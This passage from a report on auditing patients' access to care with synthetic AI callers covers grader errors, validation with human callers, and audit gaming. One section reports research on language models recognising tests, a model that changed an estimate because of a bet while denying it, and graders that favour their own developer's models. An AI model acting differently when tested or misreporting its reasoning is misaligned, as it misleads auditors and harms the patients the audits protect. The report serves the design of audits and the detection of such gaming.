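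Even perfect grading would raise the original audit's result only to 2%, because a grader can't detect failures that didn't occur during the test. In this example, changing the caller's speech matters more than improving the grader.

Choosing models from different companies is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and errors were only slightly more similar on average between models from the same company. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

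Products with different names can also use the same model. Six of the 14 voice agents in the utility-billing test used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. Their completion rates still ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%, so the software around a model affects performance too.

Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better. Tieman and Markou compared models' writing patterns by testing how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together. The excess of shared wrong answers was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. An audit team could instead run candidate graders on calls with known outcomes and choose two that seldom miss the same failures.

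Using different systems may help more with speech recognition. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, compared eleven recognizers on live dictation. One from Zoom and one from OpenAI had nearly the same error rate on quiet speech (7.4% and 7.3%) but not on whispered speech (34.7% and 8.8%). Transcribing the recorded calls again with a different recognizer could therefore expose some errors, but the synthetic caller still wouldn't whisper, hesitate or speak with a strong accent.

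Recorded human speech addresses that gap more directly. Volunteers from the groups an audit covers could record requests and answers, and software could play whichever clip fits the conversation. The recordings should come from natural conversation, because people who read from a script hesitate less. Clips can't cover every question, so the software might need a clone of the volunteer's voice for the rest. In the Turkish study, cloning brought synthetic speech closer to real speech in which sentences were hard to recognize, raising the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 in one engine. The consent and identification rules would still apply to recorded clips, since the FCC applies the telephone law to them too.

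People could also make some of the test calls. Hippocratic AI says more than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 test calls to its agents. These calls contain real human speech, but clinicians probably describe a medical problem more clearly than many patients do. Calls from a broader range of people would also help estimate how many failures the synthetic caller misses.

Human graders need to hear the call, because a transcript may already contain the error, but recording is difficult in states that require everyone's consent. They should also check some of the calls that the AI grader coded as successful, since any missed failures are among them. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar approach for panels of AI fact-checkers, in which an "accept" verdict is checked against evidence when the panel is likely to share an error. In the example, the AI grader would code 990 of every 1,000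 calls as successful and ten of those would be missed failures, so a person checking 100 of the 990 at random would expect to find only about one.

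## How an audited office or vendor could game automated calls

A badly configured AI scheduler may give test callers the same poor service it gives patients. Audit gaming means treating suspected test calls better than real ones, or at least differently. An office or its software vendor could get a flattering audit result in three ways:

- recognizing test calls and giving those callers good appointments
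- sending every machine caller down a separate path, whether or not the call is a test
- improving only what the audit scores, such as the first date offered to a new patient

No known audit of access to care has caught the kind of gaming that Madson and colleagues warned about, so the evidence comes from other industries and from experiments with language models.

### Volkswagen and Uber

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the software by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

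Uber evaded city inspectors by identifying them rather than their test rides. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) describes how Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014, while city officers posed as customers. Uber used a tool called Greyball to tag 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. According to Fortune (2017), the tool used clues such as a location near an enforcement agency or a government worker's credit card. The City of Portland reports that Uber said the program denied rides to people who violated its terms of service, including "opponents who collude with officials".

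Volkswagen and Uber both exploited differences between tests and ordinary use. Phone audits are vulnerable to the same tactic if thousands of calls arrive in one season with the same voice and story. An AI scheduler could also favor test callers without the office staff knowing, much as Volkswagen's software ran without drivers knowing. But a scheduler has fewer clues for identifying a test than Volkswagen, which knew the test procedure in advance, or Uber, which had its customers' account details.

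An insurer's result could change even if only some offices favored test callers. Suppose 40% of a network's clinicians use one vendor's scheduler, and 87% of clinicians meet the waiting-time standard whether they use it or not. If that scheduler recognized every test call and always offered an appointment within the standard, the network would score 0.6 × 87 + 0.4 × 100 = 92.2%, above CMS's 90% pass mark.

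Refusing test callers, as Uber did, could also raise a score in the marketplace surveys, because the contractor replaces clinicians it can't reach. Suppose 80 of 100 offices offer timely appointments. If 15 of the other 20 blocked the caller, the insurer would score 80 out of 85, or 94%. Random replacements wouldn't correct the result if their offices behaved the same way. But the contractor's report would show an unusually high share of nonresponsive clinicians.

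### Schedulers that nobody told to cheat

Unlike Volkswagen's software, an AI scheduler might treat test calls differently without anyone having designed it to, because language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of chats and computer tasks and asked whether each came from a test. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record was between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

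Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that larger models are better at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and real ones.

A model may notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's findings on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked after each interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But version 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for version 4.5.

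Whether a model recognizes a test matters to an auditor only if recognizing it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on models' answers.

An appointment request may be harder to recognize as a test than the tests in these studies, because it looks much more like ordinary work than an exam does. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test. When the prompt included a reminder of this role, the model used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but almost never in two sets of tests that resembled office tasks. It also used the symbol in 14.8% of its answers to real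 users' messages. None of these studies tested telephone scheduling.

A scheduler that acted on weak suspicions would also treat many patients differently. A system that caught 80% of tests and mistook 20% of real calls for tests would score roughly 0.89. If 10 of an office's next 1,000 calls were tests, such a scheduler would flag eight of them and 198 calls from patients. If it gave every flagged caller an early appointment, most of those appointments would go to patients. The audit would still overstate access, because the scheduler would favor 80% of test callers but only 20% of patients.

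An AI scheduler may also treat callers differently if it classifies them as machines. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) split 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between members. The agents favored their own group when both groups were AI, but not when the researchers said that the other group was human. Dividing points is very different from booking appointments, but the result shows that an agent's belief about who is human can change its behavior without any instruction to discriminate.

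A scheduler's written reasoning may not reveal why it offered a particular appointment. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models estimated how many spots all living giraffes have. In one case, the user had a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. A scheduler could similarly explain an early appointment as routine when it had made the offer partly because it suspected a test.

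### A separate path for machine callers

Gaming can begin innocently, with a useful service. Hughes reports that in October 2026 Zocdoc opened its booking system to patients' AI agents, which must register and get the patient's consent before booking or canceling. Zocdoc had already connected the system to Google's Gemini in August, and it added Meta's Muse on December 3, according to *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* (Pennic, 2026).

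An office that uses such a service might have its AI scheduler transfer machine callers to it. This would free the phone line and might get patients an answer sooner. But a synthetic caller would then measure how well the service works for AI agents, while most patients would still be waiting on the phone.

The two booking paths could give very different results. Zocdoc (2026) announced in August that its typical patient can be seen within 24 to 72 hours, compared with a national average of more than 31 days. These figures don't isolate the effect of the booking path, because clinicians who choose to offer appointments through Zocdoc may have more openings than others. A fair comparison would use the same clinicians, insurance plans and weeks for both paths.

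Suppose 85% of offices offer a timely appointment through the agent channel and 55% do so by phone. If 10% of patients use agents, the overall rate for patients is 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 55 = 58%, but an audit that the offices divert to the agent channel would report 85%, which is 27 points too high. If half of patients used agents, the true rate would be 70% and the error would fall to 15 points. The error would still be larger for any group that seldom used agents.

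Agents' current share of bookings is unknown. In *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?*, Kharraz (2026) reports that agent traffic on Zocdoc, which he runs, had doubled about every 10 days since early September. He doesn't say how many bookings agents completed, and an agent may view many pages without making one. DoorDash, a delivery company, had received "maybe several hundred orders in total" from outside agents, according to Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*. DoorDash handled 993 million orders in a single quarter.

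Businesses haven't settled on one way to treat agents. Search Engine Journal reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents, while Walmart planned to give them separate profiles within customers' accounts. Walmart says agents will see the same prices as people. A medical office could similarly commit to offering the same appointments by phone and through agents. Auditors could then check this by comparing the two channels at the same time.

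An auditor should at least record which path each call took. If offices sent only machine callers to an online scheduling tool, the contractor would replace those offices' clinicians in the marketplace survey, even though patients could still book with them by phone. A synthetic secret shopper also couldn't honestly use Zocdoc's channel, because no real patient has consented to the booking.

### Improving only what the audit scores

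An office can raise its score without recognizing test calls. The marketplace surveys measure the first date offered to a new patient, so a clinic could reserve early slots for new patients and make existing patients wait longer. Suppose the average wait falls from 20 business days to 14 for new patients and rises from 10 to 16 for existing patients. If the clinic sees equal numbers of both, the overall average stays at 15, but many more new patients get an appointment within the 15-day limit for primary care.

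Shortening waits for new patients need not be dishonest. New patients may have no other doctor, and regulators had a reason for choosing to measure their waits. It becomes gaming when the improvement lasts only during the survey, or when the office offers dates it expects to cancel.

Insurers can also pay for mock audits. Atlas Systems' *Ad-Hoc Provider Directory Audits That Find Compliance Gaps Before Regulators Do* advertises surveys that copy CMS's sampling method, typically covering 100 to 200 clinicians a quarter. Only the client sees the results. Patients benefit if the insurer corrects every error it finds and looks for the causes, but if it concentrates on clinicians who are likely to be in the official sample, its score will rise faster than access improves.

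Software vendors could also game an audit by repeatedly adjusting their schedulers to do well with synthetic callers. If those callers were as cooperative as the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested, a vendor's audit score could improve while patients who give short or confused answers saw little change.

### Who pays the auditor

Insurers on the federal marketplace must use third-party auditors, but they choose and pay the firms themselves. A contractor that reports failures may fear losing the client next year. It could please the insurer without falsifying calls, because CMS's inconsistent disposition codes leave room to classify calls leniently. The state will hire the contractor for the Medicaid surveys, which removes this particular conflict.

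In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues showed that payment rules can affect how truthfully pollution auditors report in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. CMS could similarly collect fees from insurers and assign the contractors itself.

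A different conflict arises if one company sells both the scheduler and the audit. The company would know how the test calls worked and would profit if its scheduler did well. Even if its teams didn't share information on purpose, they might develop both products with the same scripts. The federal independence rules described earlier concern ties to insurers and state Medicaid agencies, so a company that sells schedulers to clinics might still qualify as an auditor.

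Zocdoc shows how many roles one company can have. In May 2025, it launched Zo, an AI scheduler that answers medical offices' phones (Zocdoc, 2025). It also supplies booking technology to the insurer Blue Shield of California, according to TechTarget's *Zocdoc opens appointment scheduling architecture to health partners*. Zocdoc has published its own secret-shopper study as well. Kharraz writes that clinicians pay Zocdoc a fee when it brings them new patients, and that some AI companies that send it bookings can also earn revenue. There is no known evidence that Zocdoc sells the federally required surveys, but a company with its range of products could easily add them.

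An AI grader may favor answers labeled as coming from its own developer's models. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to score answers that all came from one language model but were labeled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent scored answers higher when they were labeled as coming from an older Anthropic model than when they were labeled as OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent favored the OpenAI label on one of two sets of answers. An auditor should therefore remove vendors' names from transcripts before a model grades them.

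A stricter rule could bar companies from auditing schedulers that they or their affiliates sell. This would remove the financial motive but wouldn't help an honest auditor notice that a scheduler was recognizing its calls. Two unrelated companies could also use the same language model and miss the same faults.

### What the defenses can't catch

Unpredictable calls are harder to recognize as tests. A contractor can vary the dates, hours, voices, phone numbers and wording, and assign these at random so that differences between scripts aren't mistaken for differences between offices. It should also avoid repeating CMS's published sample answers word for word. But new wording won't help if the scheduler recognizes any synthetic voice, or if the office has improved only the dates it offers to new patients.

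Random timing within the marketplace survey also can't reveal an improvement that lasts only from January to May, so a regulator would need to make some calls between June and December. If offer rates fell every summer, the cause might be staff vacations rather than gaming, so the regulator would also need to check the offices' schedules.

Comparing automated calls with unannounced calls by people can show whether an office or vendor treats automated callers differently. Portland made a similar comparison after it legalized Uber and Lyft in 2015. The Portland Bureau of Transportation worried that the companies might recognize inspectors who ordered rides by app and send them the best drivers. It compared those inspections with ones at the airport, where officers walked up to waiting drivers and the companies couldn't choose who was inspected.

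The bureau had inspected taxis and app-based cars more than 3,500 times and found no marked difference between the drivers in the two settings. It acknowledged that this didn't prove the companies had stopped using such tools. Differences between airport drivers and others could also have hidden some gaming.

If synthetic callers got timely appointments at 92% of offices and human callers at 80%, a phone audit would need about 127 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Comparing the two groups would not reveal gaming that relied on a trait shared by both kinds of secret shopper, such as a patient with no insurance record. It would also miss an office that reserved early slots for all new patients, because both groups would be offered the same dates.

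An auditor can use booking logs to compare test callers with real patients. If test callers were offered dates 10 days away while new patients who called the same week got dates 25 days away, the auditor would have reason to investigate. Logs that record how each appointment was booked could also show whether machine callers had access to different slots. But records of completed bookings leave out patients who gave up or were turned away, so the auditor also needs records of failed requests.

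The audited office or its vendor usually controls the call logs. According to the City of Portland, its auditor found in 2016 that the transportation bureau had not verified the ride data that companies reported. An access auditor knows when it made its test calls, so it could check a sample of the logs against them. This would reveal missing or altered records of test calls, but not false entries about patients.

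If an office uses an AI scheduler, the logs may also contain the scheduler's written reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer compared how often its model mentioned being tested during safety tests and during real use. An auditor could compare test calls with patients' calls in the same way. More mentions during test calls would be a warning sign, but the developer cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

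Regulators can ban offices and vendors from treating suspected test calls differently. Portland's 2015 rules prohibited ride-hailing companies from blocking city officials, and the city's transportation bureau later recommended fines or the loss of a company's permit for deceiving them. A similar rule for AI schedulers could let auditors inspect the schedulers' instructions and settings. This would deter a vendor from writing its own version of Greyball, the software Uber used to evade officials, but an inspector might find nothing if the language model had learned to treat test calls differently without being told to.

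## Checking and correcting synthetic results with human callers

A synthetic caller can have a different conversation from the one a person would have had, or it can misinterpret the conversation it did have. An audit team can measure both kinds of error by having people call a random subset of the same offices (the validation sample). No known audit of access to care has done this. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* lists how AI interviewers perform relative to human ones as a question for future research.

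### Calling the same offices both ways

In *Access challenges for patients with limited English proficiency*, a RAND Corporation audit, human callers phoned 386 Californian clinics in both English and Spanish within 14 days. A random half of the clinics got the Spanish call first. A validation study could follow the same plan, with one human and one synthetic call to each office.

The order of the AI and human calls has to be random, or changes in the offices' calendars between calls could look like faults in the AI. Rankin and colleagues recommend leaving two weeks or more between calls, which helps to prevent recognition but also gives the calendars time to change. *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona* used one week. The two callers need different names but should have the same insurance, make the same request and follow the same rules about holding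 and calling back.

A German audit, *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status*, avoided recognition by calling each practice only once and choosing the caller's insurance at random. Choosing between a human and a synthetic caller in the same way could show whether the two get different results on average, but not whether they would get different results from the same office.

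The validation sample should come from the audit's full list of offices, including those the synthetic caller failed to reach. If human callers phoned only the offices that had answered the AI, the study would miss every case in which the AI failed to get through a phone tree.

People should then code both calls without knowing who made them or which disposition code the software chose. They could code from the scheduler's words alone, because the caller's words might reveal which call the AI made. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a test of an AI judge in which the form for human labelers showed the judge's verdict, which can bias people toward agreeing with it.

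Two people should also code some of the calls independently. In the German mystery-caller study *Do community pharmacies unnecessarily recommend oral emergency contraception?*, a second observer followed each call, but the observers knew the study's aims and reconciled their ratings with the callers'. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate how often two independent raters would have agreed.

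Some offices should get a second human call, because two human callers can also get different results from the same office. If two human callers disagree at 10% of offices, and a human and a synthetic caller disagree at 15%, changes in office staff and appointment calendars probably explain most of the 15%.

The study should report agreement between AI and human callers separately by insurance, by language and by who or what answered the phone, such as a receptionist, a call center or an AI scheduler. This takes more calls than reporting only an overall figure. If the two callers get different results at 15% of 300 offices, the margin of error for the average gap between them is about four percentage points. For a group of 30 offices, it is about 14 points, which is too wide to show, for example, whether the AI does worse in Spanish.

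### When averages agree but offices don't

In the RAND audit, similar averages hid contradictory answers. Among 239 clinics that callers reached in at least one language, 51 (21%) told the English speaker that they weren't taking new patients and 48 (20%) told the Spanish speaker the same. But the published counts imply that 17 clinics turned away one caller for this reason and gave the other appointment details. Seven of them turned away the English speaker and ten the Spanish speaker, so these contradictions had little effect on the difference between the overall shares.

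Human and AI callers can be offered appointments at the same overall rate but get different results at individual offices. Suppose that only the human gets an offer at 24 of 300 offices, and only the AI gets one at another 24. Their offer rates are the same, but their results differ at 16% of the offices. These differences have little effect on a statewide average. They matter more when a regulator tells an insurer that a particular doctor has no openings, or when most of the AI's failures involve one group of patients.

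Research on simulated survey respondents has found a related problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared the answers of real participants in the European Social Survey to 15 attitude questions with those of 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from one participant's characteristics. The synthetic answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the people. Generating the answers again restored little of the missing variety. The study concludes that agreement with human averages is not enough to validate synthetic respondents. This supports checking synthetic callers' results for individual offices, but it doesn't predict how often those callers would be wrong, because they record what a receptionist says, while the synthetic respondents invented opinions.

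### Correcting coding errors

Human reviewers should check for coding errors first, because they can do so using calls the AI has already made. They need to measure sensitivity, the share of calls with a qualifying offer that the software codes as offers, and specificity, the share of calls without a qualifying offer that it codes as having none.

The observed offer rate combines offers that the software recognized with refusals that it mistook for offers:

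observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rogan and Gladen published the solution for the true rate in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, an observed rate of 0.55 becomes 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53. The correction is downward because the software miscodes more refusals as offers than offers as refusals. At high rates the correction is upward because there are fewer refusals to miscode. A network with a true rate of 90% would score only 86.5% and fail CMS's 90% test because of coding errors alone.

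The correction also adds uncertainty, because the team has to estimate the software's error rates. With 5,000 synthetic calls, the uncorrected 55% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If people measure the two error rates on 100 calls with offers and 100 without, the margin for the corrected 53% is about 4.5 points. Making more synthetic calls would hardly reduce that margin.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculated when this method is more precise than using the same number of human judgments directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%. By the same formula, the threshold is about 93% when the true rate is 90%. None of the seven AI judges they tested on one set of human preferences met the condition, although another judge met it on an easier benchmark.

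The formula becomes unstable when the software is only slightly better than guessing, because the denominator is close to zero. It can also produce negative rates. With a specificity of 0.90, a county with an observed offer rate of 8% would get a corrected rate of about −2%. In the test of the recommendation judge, one set of items had only three human labels usable for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch in which an AI judge flagged no defects and people confirmed 23, which no adjustment to the judge's count of zero could have recovered.

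### Correcting the calls themselves

Accurate coding doesn't help if the synthetic caller gets a refusal where a person would have got an appointment. To correct for this, the team needs the results of human and synthetic calls to the same offices. The difference estimator combines them with the rest of the audit:

estimate = average of the synthetic results + average human-minus-synthetic gap in the validation sample

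Reagan Mozer, a statistician, traces this method to survey research from the 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalized it for machine learning, where the synthetic results are usually a model's predictions. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that both methods use the same formula for an average, and Angelopoulos and colleagues also acknowledged the connection.

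Suppose a synthetic caller gets offers at 52% of 5,000 offices. At 300 other offices, chosen at random from the same list, a human and the synthetic caller both make a call. Assume that the coding is now accurate. The results are:

| Result at the same office | Offices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both callers get an offer | 144 | 48% |
| Only the human gets an offer | 33 | 11% |
| Only the AI gets an offer | 12 | 4% |
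| Neither gets an offer | 111 | 37% |

The human's offer rate is 11 − 4 = 7 percentage points higher than the AI's, so the corrected offer rate is 52 + 7 = 59%. If the 300 offices had happened to be unusually willing, with offer rates of 62% for the human and 55% for the AI, the gap and the corrected estimate would be the same. An estimate from the human calls alone would have been 62%.

To calculate the standard error, the team gives each office a gap of 1, −1 or 0. The variance of these gaps is 0.11 + 0.04 − 0.07² = 0.1451, and the variance of the 5,000 synthetic results is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496. Therefore:

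standard error = √(0.1451/300 + 0.2496/5,000) ≈ 0.023

The 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. The 300 human calls alone would have a standard error of 0.028, or a margin of about 5.5 points. About 450 human calls to randomly chosen offices would give the 4.5-point margin without any synthetic calls, so the 5,000 extra synthetic calls add about as much precision as 150 more human calls would.

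The team has to code the synthetic calls the same way in both parts of the study. If people corrected the codes for the 300 offices but left the software's codes for the other 5,000, the gap would no longer measure the error in the main audit.

### The value of scale depends on agreement

Without correction, the 5,000 synthetic calls in the example would be about as accurate as 50 human calls, because their average is seven points too low. The corrected estimate is about as accurate as one from 450 human calls. Even an unlimited number of synthetic calls would raise that to only about 500, because the 300 offices in the validation sample limit how precisely the team knows the gap.

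Disagreement reduces the value further even if the average gap stays the same. The table uses the same sample sizes and overall rates as the example. The last column is for a refinement that gives the synthetic results less weight when they predict the human results poorly. Survey researchers call it the generalized regression estimator, and machine learning researchers call it PPI++.

| Only the human gets an offer | Only the AI gets an offer | Standard error | Equivalent human calls | Equivalent with adjusted weight |
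|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0% | 1.6 points | 910 | 1,040 |
| 11% | 4% | 2.3 points | 450 | 560 |
| 16% | 9% | 2.9 points | 280 | 390 |
| 21% | 14% | 3.5 points | 200 | 330 |

In the last two rows, the simple correction is worse than using the 300 human results alone. Adjusting the weight prevents this, but the benefit is still small when the callers often disagree.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such studies: the proportional reduction in human calls is roughly the squared correlation between the synthetic and human results. In the main example, the squared correlation is about 0.50, so with unlimited synthetic calls, half as many human calls would be enough, and 300 human calls would be equivalent to at most about 600.

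Cost makes the example less favorable to automation. At the rough prices used earlier, the 5,000 synthetic calls cost $3,750, while the 150 human calls they replace would cost about $990. The synthetic calls also take 417 hours of office staff time, at five minutes each, compared with 12.5 hours for the human calls. An auditor who wanted only the statewide average should hire people to make 450 calls.

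Language models have compared even less favorably with human samples when they invent survey answers. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with the World Values Survey. In more than 86% of cases, the average of 16 randomly chosen people was closer to the population's true average than the synthetic data was. Synthetic callers hear real answers from offices, so they could do much better.

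Making many calls is more useful for comparing many places. If the 5,000 calls were divided evenly among Pennsylvania's 67 counties, each county would get about 75, enough for a margin of error of about 11 percentage points before correction. The auditor could then compare counties without correcting each one separately if the synthetic caller's average error was the same in all of them. The validation sample would have to support that assumption.

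Mozer also recommends an established survey method that assigns more of the human calls to the types of office where the errors vary most. Suppose receptionists answer at 80% of offices and AI schedulers at 20%, and the human and synthetic callers disagree at 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the disagreements cancel out within each group, the most efficient plan would assign about 100 of the 300 human calls to offices with AI schedulers, instead of their proportional share of 60. The analysis would then have to weight each group by its share of all offices.

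### Correcting a gap between insurance plans

Applying the same correction to all callers can distort the comparison an audit is meant to make. Suppose human callers would get offers at 70% of offices when they have private insurance and 50% when they have Medicaid, while the synthetic caller gets 68% and 40%. The synthetic results would then show a 28-point gap when the true gap is 20 points.

If the validation sample has equal numbers of private insurance and Medicaid calls, the average correction is six points. Adding six points to both rates gives 74% and 46%, which leaves the gap at 28 points. A larger validation sample wouldn't help, as Mozer shows for comparisons in general. Correcting each group with its own human calls solves the problem by adding two points for private insurance and ten for Medicaid.

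The formula for coding errors has the same weakness. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models' answers to exam questions, using other models as graders. In biology, the graders were much less reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models could make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct conclusion.

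For paired calls, the team needs to know whether the insurance gap at each office is the same for human and synthetic callers. Chen and colleagues show that the correlation between these gaps determines how many human calls the synthetic ones can save. This correlation can be low even if the synthetic caller predicts each plan's results fairly well. Measuring it takes four calls per office, one human and one synthetic for each of the two plans. With two weeks between calls, the four calls take at least six weeks and give staff more chances to recognize the story.

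### Human callers are not patients

The corrected 59% is an estimate of what human secret shoppers would find. Real patients might get offers at only 50% of the same offices because they give up sooner or explain their insurance less clearly. The difference estimator would then move the synthetic result further from the rate for real patients. Human and synthetic callers who follow the same script may agree closely and still miss the same obstacles.

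Checking this requires information from patients. *Accessing Primary Care* (Roberts, Elliott and Roland, 2013) describes a study in which researchers phoned 41 English general practices every month, posing as patients who wanted a routine but prompt appointment. They compared seven measures from these calls with measures from a national patient survey to test the survey's questions. An audit team could test its callers with a similar comparison, although patients' memories and expectations also affect what they report.

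### When the correction expires

A correction applies only to the caller and offices that the team tested, and an AI interviewer can change quickly. In a study by Leybzon and colleagues, the share of people who finished a survey once they had started it rose from 32% to 73% after about six weeks of technical fixes. Part of this increase came from a shorter version of the survey, but 57% of those who started the long version still finished it. The questions and calling days had also changed.

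Suppose an update raises the synthetic caller's offer rate from 52% to 57% while the human rate stays at 59%. If the team kept adding the old seven-point correction, it would report 64%. Mozer warns that companies often update language models without notice, so a team could make this mistake without knowing the model had changed.

The synthetic caller's errors may also change if more offices install AI schedulers, even if its own software stays the same. A change in the offer rate alone can bias the difference estimator. With the sensitivity and specificity from the coding example, the software's result would be two points too low in a validation sample with a true offer rate of 80%. Adding two points in an audit with an observed rate of 55% would give 57%, when the correct rate is 53%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity would still work, as Lee and colleagues explain, if both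 stayed the same.

The team should keep the software fixed and spread the human calls over the whole audit rather than finish them in a pilot. A small follow-up study wouldn't reliably show whether an old correction still holds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from seven points to two in the gap between AI and human results, the team would need both kinds of caller to phone about 900 offices before the change and another 900 after it.
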